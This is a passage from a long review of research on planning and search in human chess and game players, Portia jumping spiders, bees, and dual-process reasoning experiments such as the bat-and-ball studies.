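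For 40 people who played each other without a time limit, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it, far more than chance. The squares in its search also resembled those players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. The researchers compared 22 alternative models and found that a model had to include patterns, look-ahead and lapses of attention to predict people's choices. Observers who knew the game could tell clips of human play from clips of the model's play only 55.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People could have chosen similar moves by a different method, but their eye movements make it more likely that they looked ahead at least to some extent.

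Another 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of this gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. They estimate that players lost about 7 points because their scoring of positions became slightly less accurate. These estimates add up to 75 points, leaving about 15 unexplained. The estimates for planning and attention are too uncertain to show which mattered more.

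By the last session, players looked about one move further ahead and also moved faster. Faster responses after practice therefore don't show on their own that people have stopped searching, though Keramati and colleagues treated them as a sign that habit had replaced deliberation.

In a separate experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. The model's estimates imply that they planned around five moves ahead with 5 seconds, about 0.6 fewer than with 20, but their playing strength did not detectably change. The researchers suggest that people overlooked more patterns when they had the most time, and that this cancelled out the benefit of deeper search. With only 30 players, a small effect on strength could also have gone undetected.

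These were laboratory volunteers, so the researchers also studied people who played a version of the game on their phones for fun. They sampled 1,000 users who had each played at least 100 games. Over those games, they became stronger, planned further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns. They also became better at scoring positions, unlike the laboratory players, who had been better at it from the start.

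The finding that depth increases with expertise is more reliable than the estimates of depth. The model estimates that most players look four to six moves ahead, which is more than people report or earlier studies found. It often continues to search after its choice has settled, because it stops at random. A version that stops when more search is unlikely to change the move gives lower estimates, but depth still increases with expertise.

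In their reply, *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players searched more deeply as they improved, but describe the game, four-in-a-row, as relatively simple. A few simple patterns are enough to evaluate a position, and players can learn them within hours. Chess has many patterns that people learn only through long experience or teaching, so recognizing them could account for much more of the difference between a master and a novice. Van Opheusden and colleagues also expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess and Go, but think search and attention would improve there too. Their experiments followed beginners for a few sessions, so they can't show what happens after ten years of play.

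### Thinking longer where it helps

Online chess provides evidence about players with much more experience. Evan Russek and colleagues analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. For each position they used the chess program Stockfish to calculate

ΔU = U(move chosen after a deep search) − U(move chosen after a shallow search),

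where U is the chance of winning after the move, as judged by the deep search. The shallow search looked one move ahead and the deep one fifteen, counting each player's turn as a move. In one example, the shallow search picked a queen move that captured a pawn. The deep search found that this would let white sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, which black could prevent by offering to exchange queens. ΔU was therefore large. When both searches pick the same move, ΔU is zero.

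Players thought longer when a deep search would have helped more. In games where each player had ten minutes, they took about 6.7 seconds longer when deep search would have raised their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would have made no difference. In one-minute games, they took about 0.67 seconds longer. Thinking time followed the benefit of search more closely among stronger players at every time limit, although the effect of rating was modest.

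Players can't know ΔU without doing the search, so Russek and colleagues also estimated its expected value for a player who is unsure how good each move is. This estimate predicted thinking times better than ΔU itself did. Players slowed down when several moves might have been best, even if the one that looked best at first was correct.

The researchers also measured the value of thinking time by calculating how players' chances of winning fell as their clocks ran down. Each extra second used reduced those chances by more than the one before, and by more still when little time was left. Players' thinking times broadly fitted this pattern, but an ideal player would have sped up more as time ran out. Real players were slowest in the middle of the game, perhaps because they had decided on their opening moves beforehand.

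These findings suggest that part of chess skill is knowing when to search. A strong player may move quickly in many positions and still think hard where it matters, so fast moves in ordinary positions are weak evidence that the player has stopped searching. But thinking time doesn't directly measure look-ahead, since a player may also use it to evaluate a position or recheck a decision.

### People new to a game

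If practice gradually replaced search, we might expect beginners to search the most. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,000 people and 121 games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games were variations on tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. In some, the second player made two moves on their first turn, and in others a player who got three in a row lost.

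The researchers' model of a beginner scores each legal move by how far it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, with better moves more likely. They call this model "flat" because it looks only one step ahead. To judge whether a game is fair, it simulates a few games against itself and checks who wins. They compared it with a model of an expert, based on the four-in-a-row model, that looks about five steps ahead and scores positions in more detail.

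In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and, without playing it, estimated how likely each player was to win. The beginner model explained 81% of the variation in their average estimates, compared with 65% for the expert model and 47% for random play. The estimates of one half of the participants explained 82% of the variation in those of the other half, so the beginner model left little to explain. The model best matched how much people's estimates varied when it used about six simulated games per person.

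Another 302 people played some of the games against each other. Across 9,892 moves, the beginner model predicted their choices better than the expert model or random play. It explained players' moves best in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games in which completing a row loses. Towards the end of a game, deeper models did about as well, perhaps because people find it easier to look ahead when few moves remain.

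The beginner model evaluates about 1/500 as many positions as the expert model, but it still searches, though only one step ahead. An imagined game can run for many moves because the model follows one line of play to the end without exploring alternatives along the way. People with little knowledge of a game therefore seem to save computation by searching narrowly or shallowly rather than by not searching at all.

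Beginners in these games seem to look one step ahead, while practised players of four-in-a-row look several steps ahead. This suggests that people can learn to search deeper with practice, but the studies used different people and models, so their estimates of search depth aren't directly comparable. Collins and colleagues studied only a small family of games with familiar rules, and their model doesn't describe how people learn. A better test would follow the same people from their first game to their hundredth and use one model throughout.

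### Why recognition can increase search

Recognition can either increase or reduce search. Gobet explains that chunks and templates suggest promising moves, which helps a player look further ahead. They also help the player recall how good a position is, which can make further search unnecessary. SEARCH, Gobet's computer model of a chess player, includes both effects. In simulations, stronger players search more deeply on average. In a version with 150,000 chunks, roughly the knowledge of a grandmaster, 62% of the moves considered during look-ahead come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general heuristics.

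Suppose every chess position offers 30 legal moves. A player who considers all of them reaches 27,000 positions after three steps. A player who recognises two promising moves each time and considers only those reaches 64 positions after six steps, and could examine them in about a minute at one second each. The second player looks twice as far ahead and examines far fewer positions. But a player who immediately recognises that a move wins has no reason to look ahead at all.

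Templates may make looking ahead easier in other ways. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes that they let players store new information quickly and compensate for the fading of their mental image of the board.

The four-in-a-row study tested whether practised players recognise relevant patterns better. Participants saw a position for ten seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The 19 who had completed the five training sessions rebuilt the patterns that the model uses to score positions more accurately than 19 newcomers did. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper recognition lets people evaluate more positions in the same time and therefore plan more deeply, which would explain why players became faster and searched further. But the newcomers knew only that they had to remember squares and circles, so they may not have noticed which patterns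 mattered. The study also didn't train recognition on its own to test whether deeper planning followed.

Recognition can increase or reduce search, depending on how it changes the value of computation. Suppose that examining one more line of play would improve a decision by 3 points on average but takes effort equivalent to 5 points, so a player should not examine it. If recognition reduces the effort to 1 point, the player should. If recognition also makes the first choice so reliable that the extra line would add only 0.5 points, the player should move without examining it. Both effects can occur in the same game, because a master may know the right move in one position and need a long calculation in the next.

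Speed pressure could favour good heuristics without removing search from a trained network. *Pattern Recognition and Selective Search* compares human experts with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and relies on both recognition and search. A penalty on computation might encourage a network to learn which options deserve attention, which would also reduce the computation each search needs. Search would then be wasteful only where it improved the result by less than the penalty on that smaller amount of computation.

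## Planning-like behaviour in jumping spiders and bees

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* are much better evidence than human chess players about how small a planner can be, because their brains would fit on a pinhead. *Portia* hunts other spiders, some of which could kill it, and often takes a detour to reach a good position for an attack. In the wild, *Portia fimbriata* makes detours of more than a metre, and sometimes starts by walking away from its prey. If it works out these routes before setting off, at least some planning needs very little brain tissue.

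### Walking away from the prey

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, recreated the problem in a laboratory. ("Araneophagic" means spider-eating.) A cylinder 25 centimetres high stood in the middle of a wooden base one metre square, and the test spider started in a small pit in the top of the cylinder. Two metal rods served as routes from the base. Each rod rose 15 centimetres as a pole, ran level around a corner, climbed again, and dropped to a shallow dish. A dead spider hung from a human hair in one dish, and a hidden magnetic coil made it twitch until the test spider turned towards it.

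The test spider could see this lure from the top of the cylinder. Once it climbed down, the rim of the dish hid the lure until the spider was well along the correct rod, so it had to choose between the two poles without seeing the prey. In some arrangements, the correct pole stood on the far side of the cylinder from the lure, and the spider had to walk away from its prey to reach the pole. In others, the spider had to pass the wrong pole first.

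Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 laboratory-raised spiders that had never faced a detour, using 12 arrangements. Most of those that climbed a pole chose the correct one. The arrangements formed six pairs that differed only in which dish held the lure, and in five pairs the lure's position had a statistically significant effect on the choice. In the sixth pair, very few spiders chose either pole when the lure was in one of the dishes.

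Many spiders never chose a pole, especially around midday, when only five of 64 chose one. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest that *Portia* attempts a detour only if it can make out the route with enough confidence. Of the spiders that chose correctly, 35% gave up before reaching the dish, and another 21% reached it but didn't attack.

*Portia* walks away from its prey during detours. An earlier explanation, that jumping spiders make detours by heading for any object that brings them closer to the prey, can't account for this. Tarsitano and Jackson also found no pattern in the kinds of route the spiders attempted, such as a preference for clockwise routes or those that began towards the lure. They concluded that the spiders probably don't use a simple decision rule.

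### Detours over water

In *The execution of planned detours by spider‐eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) started each spider on a tower with a view of two boxes, only one of which contained prey. Both boxes were too far to reach by jumping, and the tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. Two winding walkways led from the platform, one to each box. After leaving the tower the spider could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the right one.

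All 15 species that Cross and Jackson tested chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. In *Arthropod Intelligence?*, a review of research on *Portia*, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) report totals of 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones, a success rate of 94%. They add that the experimenters removed the prey once the spider had left the tower, so the spider could not have found its way by seeing the prey again.

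In the wild, *Portia* also has to decide whether it needs a detour at all. Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), tested this with young *Portia africana* about four millimetres long. A ten-centimetre tower stood on a platform in a pan of water. Across the water, behind a wall that hid it from the platform, was a display of either nine dead spiders or nine pieces of brown leaf. The only walkway led to the display in three straight segments totalling about 32 centimetres, and the spider had to move away from the display to reach the start of it. In some trials, a causeway also crossed the four-centimetre gap between the platform and the display. A low wall at the back of the platform let spiders leave without getting wet.

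The table shows how many spiders made each choice. The front edge of the platform led to the causeway if there was one, and otherwise to open water.

| What the spider saw | Causeway | Front edge | Walkway | Exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaf pieces | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaf pieces | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Excluding spiders that left by the exit wall, 82% of those that saw prey went straight for the causeway when there was one, and 63% chose the walkway when there wasn't. No spider took the walkway after seeing leaves, which shows that the spiders took the detour to get to prey. It doesn't show that they planned the detour, since even a spider that couldn't plan would have no reason to visit a leaf. The effect of the causeway is better evidence that the spiders chose between routes.

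The spiders were less reliable than in the 2016 experiment. More than a third of those that saw prey and stayed on the platform went to the water's edge when there was no causeway. Of the 38 that chose the walkway, only 12 completed it within 45 minutes without doubling back. Cross and Jackson counted only trials in which the spider spent at least ten minutes on the tower, including at least four looking at the display and the routes to it, so the results describe only spiders that had looked carefully.

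### How scanning could choose the route

*Portia* inspects a scene by pointing its two main eyes at one part of it after another. Tarsitano and Jackson ended their paper by suggesting that the way the spider scans might explain its choices, and Tarsitano and Richard Andrew published a study of this in 1999. Their work and later research suggest that a spider could select a route before leaving by moving its gaze along connected features and following a few rules about when to turn. A simplified version might work like this:

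1. Look at the prey.
2. Move your gaze away from the prey along whatever connects to it.
3. If you reach a gap, turn back towards the prey and follow something else.
4. When your gaze reaches a place you can walk to, go there.

In the 1997 apparatus, a spider following these rules would look from the lure along the rod to the foot of the correct pole, wherever that pole stood. It would then walk to that pole, even if that meant moving away from the lure or passing the other pole. In the 2016 experiment, it would choose the correct walkway in the same way. In the 2019 experiment, it would take the causeway when there was one, because that was the shorter connection, and otherwise the walkway. Leaf pieces would not start the process because they aren't prey.

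The rules would also work equally well whether a route runs clockwise or anticlockwise, and whether it begins towards the prey or away from it. Tarsitano and Jackson's failure to find a pattern is therefore evidence against rules about which direction to walk, but not against rules about where to look.

Cross and Jackson reject the idea that *Portia* makes up for a small brain by using simple rules. They call it a Popperian creature, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for an animal that works out a solution in its head before acting. Their spiders had no training and only one trial each, so they could not have learned the route by trial and error. But spiders could inherit a scanning rule just as they inherit the ability to build a web. Cross and colleagues correctly reply that innate behaviour can still be flexible, but the scanning rule is flexible too, since it would work on layouts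 no spider had seen before.

We shouldn't assume that the simpler explanation is right, either. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers should base their starting hypothesis on what they already know about an animal. It gives two reasons to expect that *Portia*'s flexible behaviour comes from complex cognition: jumping spiders have large learning and memory centres for arachnids, and *Portia* hunts varied prey in varied places.

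The scanning rule also resembles search. A spider using it would follow possible connections, abandon those that fail, and stop when it finds one that works. Programmers call it search when a program solves a maze in much the same way, by working back from the exit. The program uses a stored map, whereas the spider would trace the route on the scene in front of it. In *Extended spider cognition* (2017), Japyassú and Laland develop the idea that things outside a spider's brain can do part of its cognitive work. On this view, *Portia* may not need an internal map of the walkways because it can look at the real ones.

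### What the spider has to remember

Scanning alone can't explain the spider's behaviour after it leaves the tower, because it has to remember where it was going, though it may need to remember only the start of the route. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* interprets the 2016 result as evidence that the spiders held an action plan in working memory. That plan could be as short as a single remembered place, which would be enough to get the spider to the right walkway. It could then follow the walkway.

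The 1997 spiders seem to have remembered more than this. Nearly half of those that chose the wrong route gave up at the top of its first pole, far more than gave up at the same point on the correct route. The lure was not visible from either place. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how the spiders knew they were on the wrong route, but the spiders may have remembered where the lure was or what the correct route looked like.

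Other experiments show that *Portia* remembers what it has seen. Cross and colleagues describe one in which a spider looked at a prey lure for 30 seconds before a shutter hid it for 90 seconds. Spiders were less likely to attack if the prey's species or colour had changed while it was out of sight, but turning the same prey to face another way made no detectable difference.

In another experiment, the spider saw a group of prey from one tower and saw it again from a second tower up to 21 minutes later. It was less likely to complete its journey if the number of prey had changed from one to two or from two to three, or the reverse. Changes between three and four, or between three and six, had no significant effect. Changing the size or arrangement of the prey had no detectable effect either, which suggests that the spider remembers something about number.

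These results are hard to explain unless the spider has an internal record of its prey. But the spider could respond to a change with a simple rule, such as continuing only if the scene matches what it remembers. A planner needs memory, but an animal can remember its prey without comparing ways to reach it. The evidence for longer memory is weaker. The journal's assessment of the 2025 study *Individual recognition in a jumping spider (Phidippus regius)* rated the evidence that spiders tell familiar spiders from unfamiliar ones as solid, but the evidence for individual recognition and long-term memory as incomplete.

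*Portia* also solves some problems by trial and error. When it invades another spider's web, it plucks the silk in different ways and repeats whatever gets a useful response. Researchers tested whether it could do this in an unfamiliar situation by placing spiders on an island in a tray of water, which they could leave by jumping or swimming. The researchers chose beforehand which method would work, then made small waves that pushed the spider forwards if it used that method and back if it used the other. Spiders usually repeated a method that had worked and switched after one that had failed. The behaviour is flexible, but the spider learns what each action does by trying it, not by predicting the result.

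### Bees that learn by trying

Bumblebees also solve problems that seem to need planning, but researchers can often watch them arrive at the solution gradually. In 2012 Mathieu Lihoreau and colleagues used radar to track bumblebees visiting five artificial flowers in a field. The bees began with long, irregular routes and settled on much shorter ones after trying only about 20 of the 120 possible orders for visiting the flowers.

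The researchers could explain this with a rule in which a bee compares the length of each trip with its shortest so far and, if the new trip is shorter, becomes more likely to repeat the flights that made it up. The bee has to remember distances and which flights worked well, but it never has to compare whole routes before it takes off. This is still a kind of search, but it happens over many real trips.

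In 2016 Sylvain Alem and colleagues tested bumblebees with artificial flowers under a clear sheet. The bees could get a flower's sugar water only by pulling the string attached to it. Hardly any did so without help, but many learned when the researchers trained them in small steps, and others after watching a trained bee. Bees failed when the string was coiled, so that the first tugs did not bring the flower closer. This suggests that they learn to repeat a movement when they see it working, and that they don't understand beforehand what the string will do.

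Trial and error explains less of the behaviour in a 2017 experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues. Bumblebees had to move a small ball to a marked place to get sugar water. Some first watched another bee move the farthest of three balls. When they later tried it themselves, they usually moved the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved. They had therefore learned something about the required result and weren't just copying a movement. But they may not have compared the three balls, because a bee that knew where the ball had to go could have started with whichever one it met near that place.

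### Insight in a dome

*Creative problem solving in a jumping spider* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that females of the ant-mimicking species *Toxeus maxillosus* show insight and planning when they build nests in difficult places. These spiders prefer to build in dry, protected corners. The researchers put them in a transparent dome, which has no corners, above a tray of water covered with gauze.

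Mason reports in *Are Jumping Spiders Capable of Innovation?* that 36 of the 38 spiders built a nest anyway. They stretched a flat layer of silk across part of the dome and built between it and the curved ceiling. They waited almost 19 hours on average before starting, about twice as long as spiders in a square box, then worked without stopping until they finished. Wang and colleagues consider the long delay and sudden start consistent with an "insight-like resolution".

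The delay is weak evidence of insight. A spider that kept looking for a corner until it gave up would also start late, and it might then build continuously because that is how these spiders build. Jiang (2026), who described the study's dataset under the same title, writes that the researchers moved spiders to new conditions after they completed a nest. If the dome came after other tests, the spiders may also have started late partly because they had recently built another nest. They might then have had practice at building in awkward places, even without training.

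The nest's design also has a simpler explanation. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Sex Role–Dependent Behavioral and Architectural Divergence in a Jumping Spider*, found that females' nests closely matched the shape of the container's corners. A spider that adds silk until it has a narrow space between two surfaces would produce a similar result in a dome without picturing the finished nest.

Rules like this can produce very adaptable building. *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* compared how young and adult orb-weaving spiders adjust their webs to small spaces. The young spiders have far smaller brains, but they made the same adjustments as adults on 16 of 17 measures, and no less precisely. The paper attributes this flexibility to presumably pre-programmed responses.

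Wang and colleagues' second test is harder to explain this way. They hung a piece of sponge from the dome on a string, out of the spiders' reach. Mason reports that two of the 33 spiders built no nest and 15 built one without using the sponge. The other 16 used the sponge in several ways, for example by lifting it 1.5 centimetres and building in the gap above it, or by rolling it partway into a cylinder and closing it with silk.

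This is good evidence that the spiders can use an unfamiliar object in several steps. But they could see and feel the sponge move as they worked, so each step could have prompted the next. To test for insight, researchers could hang two strings, with a sponge attached to only one, and record which string a spider pulls first. A spider that understood the connection should choose the string with the sponge before feeling the weight of either.

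### How few neurons planning needs

Cross and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain. Among insects, Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, found an average of 199,380 in the fruit fly and between about 218,000 and 226,000 in three species of mosquito. Even a whole-brain count doesn't show how many neurons any one ability needs, since most of them may be doing something else.

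In *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), Chittka and Niven argue that researchers should study the circuits behind an ability instead of relying on brain size. They cite artificial neural networks as evidence that recognising number, paying attention and sorting things into categories may need very few neurons. A few hundred neurons could be enough for counting, according to *Bigger not necessarily better, when it comes to brains* (2009), the university's announcement of their paper.

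*Counting insects* describes a model with 530 units that estimates how many items are in view. It reliably distinguishes two items from three but does barely better than chance with three and four, which resembles the limit researchers found in *Portia*. The spider may use a different method, since it usually takes a minute or longer to respond. Even so, 530 neurons would be less than 0.3% of a fruit fly's brain.

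An animal can also move in ways that make a task easier. Lab Manager's *Bees Can Count with Small Number of Nerve Cells in Their Brains* reports that a small simulated circuit could estimate number reliably when it received the same visual input as a real bee doing the task. *Portia*'s scanning might similarly turn a complicated layout into a series of simple checks.

None of these models plans, so we can't use them to estimate how many neurons planning needs. But the spider's problem is very small. Suppose each of two walkways has four segments, and the spider checks whether each segment connects to the next. It needs at most eight checks, and the same circuit can make them one after another. A third walkway would add at most four checks, which would take more time but hardly any more neurons. Chess is harder because each move changes the board, so the player has to imagine and remember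 positions they can't see.

*Portia* seems to compensate for its small brain by taking more time. The spiders in the causeway experiment could spend up to an hour on the tower before setting off. Penalizing a circuit's size might therefore not prevent this kind of route-finding, but strictly limiting the number of steps could.

### Cheap search or cheap rules

The bee experiments with flowers and strings mostly show that rules needing little computation can look like search when we see only the final performance. The detour experiments with *Portia* are harder to classify. They show that an animal with a tiny brain can choose a route to a goal before setting off and keep going when the goal is out of sight. If tracing a route by eye counts as search, search can take very little computation, at least when the whole problem is in view and stays still. But the experiments don't show that *Portia*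 predicts the results of its actions from an internal model, which a stricter definition of search would require.

Researchers could test this by letting a spider see the prey and half the route from one tower, and the other half from a second tower. No single scan would connect the prey to the start of the route, so a spider would have to combine two memories to choose correctly. They could also teach spiders that they slip off walkways of a certain colour, then offer a short route in that colour and a long safe one. A spider that only followed connections would choose the short route, while one that predicted what would happen on each should choose the long one.

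Until an experiment of this kind succeeds, *Portia* is weak evidence that pressure to limit computation allows general planning. It is much stronger evidence that a small system can pursue a goal effectively without general planning. A trained network that reaches its goals by unfamiliar routes might likewise be predicting the results of its actions, or it might be following a rule that happens to suit the layouts it encounters.

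## Whether deliberate reasoning becomes automatic

Fast behaviour can be as hard to interpret in people as in spiders. Someone who answers a question at once may be relying on a rough rule, or may have worked through similar questions before and no longer have to. With people, though, researchers can pick problems on which the rough rule fails, teach the right method, and see how quickly people then use it.

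### Intuition first, correction later

Jonathan Evans, Keith Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman defended the best-known account of how people solve such problems, the *default-interventionist* theory. In this theory, System 1 quickly produces an answer. System 2 may then check and correct it, but doing so takes time and effort, so people often keep their first answer.

The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked how much the ball costs, most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. According to *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, *Thinking, Fast and Slow* used the problem to argue that people trust their intuitions too much and avoid mental effort because they find it at least mildly unpleasant.

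In another kind of problem, a stereotype competes with a *base rate*, which is how common something is in a group. A study includes 995 accountants and five clowns, and one person picked at random is funny. Asked whether that person is more likely to be a clown or an accountant, many people say a clown. But even if clowns were ten times as likely as accountants to be funny, the person would be an accountant about 95% of the time.

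The theory implies that people who solve these problems usually think of the wrong answer first and then correct it. Earlier experiments found that correct answers take longer and that people make more mistakes when they have only two seconds to respond. Bago and De Neys point out in *Fast logic?* (2017) that neither result shows that the wrong answer came first, since people who answered correctly might have deliberated from the start.

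### Asking the same question twice

To find out what people think of first, researchers ask for two answers. Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced this *two-response method* in 2011, and later versions make it harder to deliberate before the first answer. A strict version works roughly like this:

1. The participant memorises a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, which occupies the working memory that deliberation needs.
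2. A problem appears, and the participant has a few seconds to give the first answer that comes to mind.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100, then picks out the memorised pattern from several others.
4. The same problem appears again, and the participant can take as long as they like over a final answer.

Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with 419 people in total. One relied only on instructions to answer quickly, and the others added a deadline, a memory task or both. The deadline was three seconds, because another group had needed almost that long just to read a problem and click on an answer. Participants solved base-rate problems and logic problems. In the logic problems, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from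 the statements.

The table shows how often each pair of answers occurred on problems where intuition and logic conflicted.

| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 57% | 48% |
| Correct | Correct | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10% | 6% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3% | 4% |

The theory correctly predicts that many people will stay with a wrong answer. But when people's final answer was correct, their first answer had also been correct in 75% of cases for the base-rate problems and 88% for the logic problems. Adding the deadline and the memory task did not make this less common.

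Some of those correct first answers may have been lucky, because each problem had only two options. On the control problems, where the intuitive answer was also correct, people's first answers were wrong about 8% of the time for base rates and 23% for logic. Similar slips on the harder problems could have produced correct first answers at about the same rates. The actual rates were 33% and 46%, so luck might account for up to half of the correct first answers to the logic problems, but only up to about a quarter of those to the base-rate problems.

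Confidence ratings suggest that many people noticed a conflict even when they got the problem wrong. On base-rate problems, people who gave the wrong answer both times were about 6 points less confident in their first answer than on control problems. The drop for logic problems was not statistically significant. People who started with the correct answer and then abandoned it showed a larger drop, of 21 points for base-rate problems and 25 for logic problems.

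Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, argues that when one mental process interferes with another, such evidence reveals little about how the disrupted process works by itself. If the clown stereotype interferes with using the base rate, a wrong answer reveals little about how well the person could use base rates without the stereotype. Lower confidence doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who sees the number 995 might feel uneasy about answering "clown" but still be unable to work out the right answer from it.

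People's final answers to moral dilemmas and final decisions about sharing money also usually match their first responses, according to De Neys (2023) in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the method to simpler tests of control, such as the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. In these tests, correct final responses were often correct from the start. De Neys also cites a large study of reasoning problems in which preventing deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

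Deliberation helps, but less than the default-interventionist theory suggests. De Neys accepts that no experiment can completely rule out a moment of deliberation before the first answer. The theory doesn't specify how many seconds or how much mental load separates intuition from deliberation, so its defenders can always ask for a shorter deadline.

### Deciding when to deliberate

De Neys also raises a problem with the theory's logic. If System 2 starts work when an intuition conflicts with the deliberate answer, the person must already have the deliberate answer in order to notice the conflict. A brief check by System 2 doesn't solve this, because a check good enough to reveal the conflict would make the longer deliberation unnecessary, and a weaker check would miss the conflict. Running both systems all the time would avoid the problem but waste the effort that a fast system is supposed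 to save.

De Neys's solution is that System 1 can produce both answers. Each intuition has a strength, and the person feels uncertain when the strengths are close. Enough uncertainty starts deliberation, which continues until one answer is clearly stronger. If the clown stereotype has a strength of 0.9 for one person and the base rate only 0.2, that person answers "clown" without deliberating. For someone else the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, so they deliberate. This fits the confidence ratings, since the people who changed their answers had been the least sure of them.

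The comparison takes little computation because both intuitions are already there. It resembles the rules for valuing computation that Lieder and Griffiths and others proposed, but it can miss the stakes. Thinking is worth more when $1,000 depends on the answer than when $1 does, yet uncertainty can be the same in both cases. The signal also fails when a wrong intuition has no serious rival, which may be why so many people say "10 cents" and never reconsider. Newman and Thompson (2023) criticize the proposal in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring* and attribute to De Neys the claim that dual-process theory has the gap the proposal is meant to fill.

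### Where correct intuitions come from

If some people can solve these problems intuitively, they may have been born with a feel for logic or may have acquired it through earlier reasoning. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility by teaching the bat-and-ball problem to people who didn't already know the answer. They briefly explained why 10 cents gives the wrong total and 5 cents the right one, and repeated the explanation with different objects and prices. A control group tried the same problems without the explanation.

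Before and after this, participants solved similar problems with the two-response method. In one problem, an office has 150 pens and pencils, with 100 more pens than pencils. Participants had eight seconds to type a first answer while remembering a pattern. In earlier studies, people with unlimited time usually took more than 30 seconds to solve the bat-and-ball problem correctly.

In the second study, which analyzed 90 participants, correct first answers rose from 8% to 54% in the trained group and from 5% to 11% in the control group. After training, people gave correct first and second answers on 52% of the problems and corrected a wrong first answer on only 10%. The explanation used in the training had mostly improved their intuitions and had done little to help them correct themselves.

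The quantities changed from problem to problem, so people can't have been recalling a stored answer. But they might have learned a trick, such as halving whatever number comes to mind. To test this, Boissin and colleagues added problems in which halving gives the wrong answer. In one, a bat and two balls cost $2.60 together, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The number that comes to mind is 60 cents, but half of that is the price of both balls, so one ball costs 15 cents. Correct first answers to these problems rose by 23 percentage points in the trained group, compared with 6 in the control group. That is only half the improvement on the ordinary problems, but a halving trick would have produced none.

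The learning was still narrow. If four carpenters make four chairs in four hours, 40 carpenters also need four hours to make 40 chairs, but many people say 40. People trained on bat-and-ball problems improved no more on problems like this than people who had no training.

The effect also partly faded. When 34 of the trained participants returned two months later, they gave correct first answers to 40% of the problems, compared with 58% immediately after the training. With time to think, they solved 52%, up from 12% before the training.

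This is a form of compilation, but it happened much faster than the habits of action that people and rats form over hundreds or thousands of trials, because many people needed only a few explanations. Boissin and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a handful of people worked out the solution themselves after seeing several such problems, and then usually answered later ones correctly straight away. Understanding a method may therefore matter more than repeating it, at least for a calculation this short.

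In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) applied similar training to base-rate problems and the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. After the training, people's intuitions were again more often correct and less often based on stereotypes. *Debiasing System 1* compares this with how experts come to respond intuitively where they once needed effort, as when strong chess players recognise good moves.

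Differences between people fit the same explanation, though the evidence is less conclusive. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that adults with greater cognitive capacity stand out mainly for having correct intuitions, not for correcting wrong ones. They may have practised more or learned more from the same practice. But they might also deliberate fast enough to finish before the deadline for intuitive answers.

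If correct intuitions come from practice, children should have fewer of them. Laura Charbit and colleagues gave base-rate problems to more than 300 French students, about half aged around 12 and the rest around 17. Petrova (2026) reports in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* that the older students gave more correct first answers. Their answers also improved when they had time to think, while the younger students' answers hardly did. Among the older students, those with higher cognitive ability were best at correcting their mistakes, but unlike able adults, they were not much more likely than their classmates to be right the first time.

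These results suggest that people first can't solve the problem, then solve it by deliberating, and later solve it intuitively. But 17-year-olds differ from 12-year-olds in more than their practice with probability. The study also compared different students at one time, and the bat-and-ball problem couldn't provide a second test because it was too hard for both age groups. The training experiments are better evidence of what causes the change because the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

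### Logic or surface cues

A correct fast answer may not come from logic. In some experiments, people judge only whether a conclusion is believable. They do worse when the conclusion's validity conflicts with its believability, even though the task doesn't require logic. Many researchers took this to mean that people work out validity automatically. Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *Logical intuition is not really about logic*. In *Illusory intuitive inferences*, Ghasemi, Handley and Howarth (2023) propose instead that people use *matching heuristics*, which respond to how well the wording of a conclusion matches the statements before it.

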